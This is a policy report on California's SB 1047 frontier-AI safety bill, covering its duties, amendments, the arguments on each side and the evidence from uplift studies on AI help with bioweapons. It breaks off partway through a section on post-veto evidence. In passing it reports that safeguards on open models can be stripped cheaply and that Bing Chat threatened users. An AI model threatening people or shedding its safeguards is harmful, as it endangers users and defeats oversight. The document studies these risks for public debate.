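# Were frontier AI catastrophic risks concrete enough to justify California's SB 1047?

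## What would SB 1047 have required, and how heavy was the burden?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it to lower the chance that such a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, cripple critical infrastructure or do comparable damage on its own. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after months of dispute over whether those dangers were real enough to justify legislation.

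A law like SB 1047 is justified if the evidence of danger is strong enough to support the duties it imposes. Light duties need less evidence than heavy ones, so this report examines the duties first.

### Which models, and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of a *covered model*, which at first meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The term also included any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. Newsom later criticised this reliance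 on size and cost.

No model on the market met the definition in mid-2024. No publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, according to *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), an open letter of 1 July to two of the bill's loudest critics. The duties would have started with the next generation of models.

What developers had to guard against was *critical harm*, which meant any of these:

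- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
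- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. With this exclusion, the bill adopted a version of *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or library.

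The words "ordinary person" were added late and narrowed the exclusion. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a recipe for a bioweapon. Each paper is public, but an ordinary person could not combine them that way, so the harm would count. *My takes on SB 1047*, a forum post, objected that the "ordinary person" of tort law seems to know very little, which could leave even basic facts about computers outside the exclusion. The bill did not specify how much an ordinary person knows.

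### The duties, in order

Most of the work began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by expert and well-funded attackers, with security proportionate to the model's risks. It had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", meaning it could halt training and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol and make senior staff responsible for following it.

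The protocol, the bill's central requirement, had to describe the developer's protections, its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The tests had to address what other people might later turn the model into, for instance by removing its safeguards. The developer had to review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the Attorney General on request. It could choose its own tests and safeguards as long as it took *reasonable care*, the ordinary legal standard of what a careful developer would do in the circumstances.

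Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records that a third party could use to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The strictest clause would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not have used such a model itself, except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law.

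The bill would also have imposed recurring duties. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. A safety incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft or escape of a model's parameters, the failure of critical controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

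The bill would also have barred developers from preventing employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a breach of its requirements or an unreasonable risk, or retaliating against those who did. Developers would have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harms would have counted as employees.

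### What a violation would have cost

Only the Attorney General could enforce these rules, except that employees could seek a court order against retaliation. The maximum fine depended on the cost of the model's training compute. If a developer spent $100 million on that compute, then skipped the tests in its own protocol and someone was injured as a result, the state could seek up to 10% of the compute cost, or $10 million, for a first violation and up to 30%, or $30 million, for a later one. The developer would owe no fine if the lapse hurt nobody, caused no property damage or loss, and created no imminent threat to public safety.

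The fines were therefore small compared with the harms the bill addressed. A $10 million fine is one-fiftieth of $500 million, the least damage a cyberattack could cause and still count as a critical harm. Companies had more to lose from the other remedies the Attorney General could seek, which were monetary damages, punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors was conclusive, so even a good protocol would not have guaranteed that a company met the standard.

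Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) described the amended bill as allowing suits only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. But the bill also allowed fines for lesser harms and injunctions before any harm had occurred, though Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

### How the bill changed on its way to Newsom

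Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*) by 32–1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The Assembly voted 48–16 for it on 28 August, and the Senate voted 30–9 for it the next day (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*).

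By then, the amendments of 15 August had made the bill much less burdensome. Earlier versions would have set up a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state seek penalties before any harm occurred. Companies would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and their protocols would have had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. The amendments removed all of these provisions and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Brookings judged that this change gave up some rigour for more legal certainty, since courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care.

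Many of these changes followed a letter of 23 July from Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company took a "support if amended" position. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to dictate methods, and that the law should instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

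| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | In part: fines needed harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions remained broader |
| Weigh the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
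| Drop the perjury clause and the rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Set the fine-tuning floor at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | In part: $10 million |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No: 72 hours |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No, though their own obligations became lighter |
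| Delete the open-ended fourth category of critical harm | No |

In Anthropic's second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He thought companies like his could feasibly comply. He still worried about injunctions before any harm had occurred, how auditors would interpret "reasonable care", and the short reporting deadline, but he wrote that these burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state applied the law with restraint.

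This is useful evidence on cost because it comes from a company that would have had to comply. But that company already had its own protocol, and a developer starting from nothing would have paid more, though there were probably few such developers. Supporters saw the bill as formalising promises that most developers had already made, at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). When Anthropic endorsed the successor bill, SB 53, in 2025, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's earlier description of flexible protocols whose details were up to the companies.

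The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) expected the costs to spread much further. In a letter to Wiener of 2 August, it warned that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million and that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no released model was yet covered. Raising $100 million is also different from spending it on computing for one model. The firm more plausibly predicted that more developers would cross the bill's thresholds as training runs grew.

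### Would it have ended open-weight releases?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li gave the best-known warning about the bill's effect on these models. In a *Fortune* article of 6 August, Li (2024) argued that the shutdown rule amounted to a "kill switch". She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete, and that universities would lose the models they use for teaching and research. She also objected that the original developer would be held responsible for other people's misuse. Andreessen Horowitz made the narrower point that the bill's text applied the shutdown duty to every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it.

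Andreessen Horowitz had a case under the bill's early August text. According to Brookings, a June amendment limited the shutdown duty for copies and modified versions to those "controlled by a developer", but did not apply that limit to "a covered model". Wiener had said all along that he did not intend to include models that developers no longer controlled. The August amendments applied the limit in both places, so the final bill did not require developers to be able to shut down those models.

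The final bill also moved responsibility towards large fine-tuners. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. Spending less than $10 million brought no duties, which exempted practically every student and small company Li had in mind. According to Calvin, the original developer would be responsible for a bad actor's modified version only if the original model had materially helped.

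Some liability remained, and it weighed more on open releases than on closed ones, although the ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk applied to both. If tests showed that a model, with its safeguards removed, could materially help someone make a biological weapon, a company that kept the model on its own servers could still filter requests, watch for abuse and shut the service down. Publishing the parameters would give up all three controls. Brookings noted that determined users could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might well find an unrestricted release of dangerous capabilities careless. For a model whose tests showed no such capability, the bill imposed few obstacles to release beyond the paperwork.

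The drafting here was also clumsy. Read literally, the definition of a "covered model derivative" included a modest fine-tune only if it cost *more* than $10 million, so a cheaply altered copy seemed to fall outside it. A developer might have used that gap in court, but it would not have helped much, since the developer's tests had to address fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and harm that the original model materially enabled still counted. In a letter of 19 August on the site of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), critics welcomed the flexibility and clarity that the amendments added but still found substantial problems with the bill's underlying design.

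### New liability, and jail?

In a June 2024 letter, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and roughly 140 AI startups made the most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, added that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, and compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

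Wiener replied, correctly, that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model could not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz answered that officers would have to swear to guesses about the size of future risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable risk, making the certificates less informative. This was a fair objection to the certificates, but it gave little reason to expect that officers would go to prison. The August amendments deleted the perjury clause, and the bill that reached Newsom created no new criminal liability.

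The dispute over civil liability was closer. Wiener argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that his bill was narrower because it allowed a suit only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. His description of the bill does not hold up. Three weeks later, Anthropic read the same bill as letting the state seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred, and the sponsors' summary of the August amendments describes the harm requirement as new.

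Legal scholars mostly backed the first half. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024) that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and that frontier developers already faced considerable liability under it. Bryan Choi agreed in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that courts need no new statute to hear such claims. Ramakrishnan found in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and that it can cover open-source releases.

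It is much less clear how far the duty extends when a third party misuses the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected some courts to hold a developer responsible for foreseeable misuse and others to refuse, just as American courts have split over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. Choi thought a developer's defence would be strongest if someone else had retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. SB 1047 would have weakened that defence by requiring developers to plan for such changes.

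Andreessen Horowitz had argued that contracts between developers and users already limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. Those limits are of little use against claims by strangers who suffer physical injury, since they have signed no contract. They matter more for a cyberattack whose $500 million of damage is mostly lost business. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law gives only narrow protection against economic loss, so the bill may well have added real liability for such attacks.

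Some lawyers thought even this was too little. Gabriel Weil, writing in Lawfare about an earlier version, called the bill's rules reasonable but wanted developers to pay for the harm they cause even when they have been careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued against relying on lawsuits alone, because the threat of damages cannot deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Ramakrishnan added that fear of liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers.

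Negligence law also doesn't apply until someone gets hurt. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police can write a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence. SB 1047's requirements for protocols, audits and incident reports were like traffic laws in that they applied whether or not anyone was hurt, and they were the bill's main addition to existing law. After the August amendments, the state could still ask a court to order a developer to comply, but it could seek a fine only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

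## Why did some call the risks foreseeable and others speculative?

SB 1047 would have required protocols and audits before any model had hurt anyone, so its critics asked why anyone should expect one to. Supporters called the harms foreseeable, meaning that a careful developer could anticipate them, while opponents called them speculative. They disagreed both about what AI models could do and about how much a state has to know before it legislates.

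### Evidence of harm and evidence of capability

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the sceptical case in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and thought the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She wrote that discrimination and misinformation were already hurting Californians and that the bill largely ignored them. She also doubted that developers could do the required testing, because no standard test could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm.

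Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He was worried about new pathogens and about cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks. "Terminator" scenarios, whatever one thought of them, were "not the focus of this legislation", he wrote. He cited press reports that models were nearing a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons, along with warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and the federal standards agency, NIST. One expert who had tested a model said such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Wiener also listed nine other bills then before the legislature that addressed harms Lofgren thought more urgent, such as deepfakes and discrimination.

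Wiener was right about the bill's scope, since $500 million of damage is far short of human extinction. His response to the remark about scientific evidence was weaker, because it relied mostly on expert opinion about where models were heading and companies' statements about their own products. Lofgren was asking for evidence of harm, while Wiener was describing a trend in capability. Both could be right, because a model can get steadily better at a dangerous task without anyone dying.

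Groups on both sides of the bill claimed more than the facts supported. In a letter urging a veto, NetChoice (2024) and seven other trade and policy groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the lack of a past attack does not rule out a future one. The groups also cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills by themselves and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is correct, it has little bearing on whether a person could use a model to attack a power grid. Writing for the youth group Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, Gandhi claimed in *Setting the Record Straight* that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". He cited models that had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons and a modified GPT-4 that could do some basic hacking, but no critical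 harm had resulted from these capabilities.

Lofgren's point about testing was a good one, but it didn't clearly favour waiting, because if tests can't reliably show that a model is dangerous, they can't reliably show that it is safe either. Wiener conceded that NIST had published only draft guidance, but replied that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act.

No existing model met the bill's definition, so forecasts of the next generation mattered more than the record of the current one. In a September post quoted in VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience and their "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be". He was replying to Hinton's endorsement of a letter from more than 100 current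 and former employees of leading AI companies. Some of those employees had probably seen models that outsiders had not, but outsiders had to take their word for it. LeCun said more about why he thought his opponents were wrong than about why he expected slow progress. He also predicted that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die", in remarks quoted by Lovely (2024) in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*.

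### Models or uses?

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thought the bill had the wrong target. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the finished product, because the motor's maker cannot control where the motor ends up. He approved of measures against particular uses of AI, such as a Senate bill on deepfake pornography and federal action against fake product reviews. He urged Newsom not to give in to "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms".

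Ng's rule works well when authorities can find and deter the user, as they often can with fake reviews. But someone building a biological weapon already risks prison, and prosecuting them after an attack would not undo the deaths. The motor is also a poor comparison for the cases the bill covered. A motor supplies the same rotation to a blender and a bomb, but a model that gives working instructions for a pathogen supplies the dangerous part itself, and its developer can test for that ability before release.

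Ng added that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its technology. But the bill did not require a guarantee. Brookings pointed out that even the bill's earlier, stricter wording, "reasonable assurance", explicitly did not mean full certainty.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that the bill would benefit the AI industry itself. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. In *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, he recalled the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Regulators tightened the rules, costs rose, and nuclear power stopped expanding for 30 years. He feared that one AI disaster could do the same to AI. He admitted that stricter rules might not have prevented the accident, and the comparison doesn't show how likely an AI disaster is. But it gives a company that already takes the possibility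 seriously a selfish reason to accept modest rules early. For timing, he relied on Anthropic's warning that the risks could emerge in "as little as 1-3 years".

### How much proof does a law need?

Hendrycks also wrote that if the risks were fictitious, developers had no reason to fear liability. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had already made this argument to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 7 August. If the risks were science fiction, they wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them".

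This is roughly right about damages, since a developer whose model never contributes to a catastrophe will not have to pay for one. But it is wrong about compliance, because the developer of a covered model would have had to pay for security, tests and audits even if AI models turned out to be useless for building weapons. Someone who is sure that no catastrophe will happen can reasonably object to those costs.

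The four made a better argument in their letter when they pointed out that large developers had already promised many of these measures. They admitted that the danger's "exact nature and timing" were uncertain, but judged it probable enough to justify testing. They saw a real possibility that catastrophic risks would emerge "within years, rather than decades". They predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look even more clearly like a mistake within a year, once more capable systems came out.

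A week later Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to Fei-Fei Li, whose objections were mainly about cost. *Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange the article. Bengio called the bill a "bare minimum" against "foreseeable risks". His best reason for acting before the evidence was complete was that a developer cannot take back an open-weight model. People were already using one to generate child sexual abuse images on a huge scale, against its terms of use, and "we can never go back", he wrote. He also objected to letting companies "grade their own homework", but the bill he was defending left the risk assessment to them.

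Other people thought that forecasts, even from eminent scientists, were too weak a basis for new law. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collected several versions of this view in order to argue against it:

- Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems".
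- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate.
- Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, Li among them, wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence.

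Casado's standard is the hardest to meet, and it would delay almost any new AI rule until researchers had settled the marginal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has less force against SB 1047 because the bill was mostly about weapons and cyberattacks, where researchers can at least measure how much a model adds to what a search engine provides. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence for burdensome policies, so their principle counts against the bill only if the bill was burdensome.

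All three reflect a sensible worry that a legislature acting early may write the wrong tests into law and make companies pay for useless precautions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had raised a similar concern in June 2024, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). He thought the bill came too early and that companies should first agree among themselves on a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for making safeguards stricter as models improve. He gave the bill qualified support in August, after amendments had eased its requirements, so he needed less evidence to accept it.

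Casper and colleagues replied that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating can prevent that proof from being gathered. AI companies hold much of the information about frontier models and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly warn firms against writing down dangers, because a plaintiff may later find the document. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

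Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because risk assessments, audits and incident reports would produce the missing evidence.

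This is a good defence of most of SB 1047. Its protocols, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections all have close counterparts among the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. But the bill also required adequate security and a working shutdown, whereas they would only have developers document their security and any shutdown procedures. Its ban on releasing a model at "unreasonable risk" was plainly a substantive rule too. Justifying these requirements takes evidence of danger, which the argument from ignorance can't provide.

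Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They set a line from Lofgren and her colleagues beside 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, and the two sound alike. But by 1965 there was already strong evidence that cigarettes were killing people, whereas no AI catastrophe had happened by 2024. The ozone hole, which they also mention, is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage first and the prediction led people to look for it.

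### Danger, cost or jurisdiction?

Much of the opposition didn't dispute the danger. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August that declared its support for federal regulation. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI had also told Wiener that serious AI risks were national security issues and so a federal matter, which treats the risks as real. Wiener answered that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill. He had told Lofgren that Congress had passed almost no major technology law since "computers used floppy disks". Gandhi added that Congress could still override California whenever it passed such a law.

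The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) likewise called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal work. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and agreed with Li about its cost to smaller developers (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*).

Supporters mainly argued that AI could be dangerous. Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called backing the bill "a tough call" but compared AI to any other product that might endanger the public. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, counted more than 100 organisations and companies behind the bill,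 including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Hollywood figures such as Mark Ruffalo and Rosie Perez also backed it. Their support showed that the coalition was broad, but actors have no special knowledge of what AI models can do.

| Who | Position | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | Jurisdiction and cost |
| Former OpenAI researchers | For | Danger |
| Google and Meta | Against | Cost |
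| U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet | Against | Jurisdiction |
| NetChoice and allied groups | Against | Danger (unproven) and cost |
| More than 100 current and former AI company employees | For | Danger |
| Elon Musk | For | Danger |
| Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress | Against | Danger (unproven) and cost |
| Nancy Pelosi | Against | Cost |
| SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood figures | For | Danger |
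| The three co-sponsors | For | Danger, and public control over large technology companies |
| Many effective altruists and LessWrong readers | For | Danger, up to human extinction |

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members see AI as a threat to human survival. It overlaps with the community around the online forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, which published the supporters' account of the fight. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of EA-affiliated groups backing the bill as "EA just doing EA things". But Wiener and two of the co-sponsors told Lovely that they worried far more about catastrophes well short of extinction. Even if some supporters also feared extinction, that doesn't make the risk of a cyberattack on the grid imaginary.

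Each side accused the other of acting out of financial interest. Lovely, who plainly favoured the bill, reported in The American Prospect that Lofgren and two of her co-signatories, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had together received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. Pelosi's household held at least $16 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI and in Li's start-up, and Li's *Fortune* article did not mention her connection to the firm. Casper and colleagues found that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors, including Li, had company ties that the article did not mention.

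On the other side, Hendrycks advised Musk's xAI, and his centre took money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Ng accused some makers of closed models of lobbying for rules that would cripple open-source rivals, but that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's and Google's opposition to this bill. The employees who urged Newsom to sign are harder to dismiss as self-interested, since several of their companies opposed the bill. They could still have been sincere and overestimated what they were building, as LeCun thought.

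### What did voters think?

Both sides cited polls to claim public support. The 77% support that Gandhi cited came from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned. The opponents' poll was Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several more. Its July poll found 59% support (AIPI, 2024). It wrote the questions for its September poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

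| Poll of Californians | What respondents heard first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May, 800 likely voters | Companies must test for catastrophic harms such as biological weapons and add "reasonable safeguards" | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July, 1,000 people | The case for safety precautions, then opponents' warnings of "fear mongering" and red tape | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August, 1,005 likely voters | A new state agency, large fines for "small startup companies", and jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
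| AIPI with Ball, September, 1,018 likely voters | The bill's main duties and the best arguments of both sides | 62% | 25% |

The 77% figure measures support for a favorable summary of the bill, which gave no opposing arguments and left out the perjury clause and the new regulator, both still in the bill in May. The opponents' question was worse. Rosenblatt first told respondents that AI might bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs, then described fines on small start-ups, though the bill covered only the most expensive models. Wiener called it a "push poll", meaning one designed to produce a particular answer. In fairness, the new state agency was still in the bill during the polling, and amendments removed it three days after the polling ended.

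The September poll is the best guide because a supporter of regulation and a critic of the bill agreed to its wording. It suggests that roughly six in ten voters backed the bill after hearing each side's case. It also suggests that most voters were willing to legislate before a disaster happened, though it can't establish whether the danger was real.

Voters' answers about whether California or the federal government should set AI policy depended on whether the question mentioned that Congress might do nothing. Rosenblatt asked which level of government was best placed to set AI policy, and 51% chose the federal government while 25% chose the state. AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, and 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% still wanted to leave it to the federal government.

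## What did the evidence show in 2024, and what has it shown since?

There are three grades of evidence for the harms named in SB 1047. The strongest is a harm that has already happened. The second is the *uplift study*, in which researchers give one group an AI model and another only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do a task. The weakest is the *capability test*, which measures what a model can do by itself. A high score doesn't show that anyone has used the model to hurt people, or that an ordinary person could.

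In 2024 there was no evidence of the first grade and little of the second. One important result came out in September, between the legislature's final vote and Newsom's veto.

### Biological and chemical weapons in 2024

In January 2024 the think tank RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a red-team study, in which researchers play the attackers. Twelve teams of three spent seven weeks planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The plans made with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that small between so few teams (p = 0.64), and the experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

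The RAND study had only 12 teams, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Differences in the teams' skills seem to have mattered more than the chatbots, and one chatbot refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the internet. Both models dated from the summer of 2023. Because the study covered only planning, Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its results in concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack.

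OpenAI published a larger experiment the same month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists with access had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25.

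Neither gain was statistically significant under the stricter threshold OpenAI used. Researchers who make many comparisons at once usually demand a stronger result from each one, because they are likely to get a few false positives. OpenAI noted that if it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have counted as significant. It also pointed out that a stricter threshold guards against false alarms, while in this field a missed warning could do far more harm. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

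OpenAI also found that dangerous biological information was easier to get online than it had expected. This weakens the case made by the bill's supporters, since SB 1047 excluded harm from readily available information. It also suggests that something other than information holds attackers back, such as laboratory skill. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, with a median of zero deaths.

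Lofgren cited a review of this early research in her case against the bill. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined seven studies of how people might misuse open-weight models, and judged six of them incomplete as evidence of marginal risk. The study on biological weapons, for instance, gave no evidence that open models added to the danger from existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that researchers had done too little work to tell how large the danger was, and added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Their review supports Lofgren's complaint about thin evidence, but it doesn't show that the models were safe.

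OpenAI's assessment of its new o1 models, dated 12 September, came out between the vote and the veto. OpenAI (2024) rated the models "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the second of four levels (low, medium, high and critical). It judged that they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but not non-experts, who would lack the laboratory skills. Biologists compared answers from o1-preview, before its safety training, with answers written by human experts, and preferred the model's for accuracy 72% of the time, compared with about 52% for the older GPT-4o.

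This was a real increase in capability, and Newsom could have known about it, although the legislators could not. The evidence for the reassuring half of the judgment was weaker. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on LessWrong, objected that OpenAI released o1-preview while it was still developing the hands-on laboratory test to check whether the model helped novices. A "high" rating would have required the company to reduce the risk before release. There was even less evidence on chemical weapons, because OpenAI concentrated on biology, which it thought had the lowest barriers to entry.

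### Biological weapons since the veto

Models soon did very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test, even on questions in their own specialties. But the questions are extremely hard, so a model can beat most experts and still get many answers wrong. Experts score only 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

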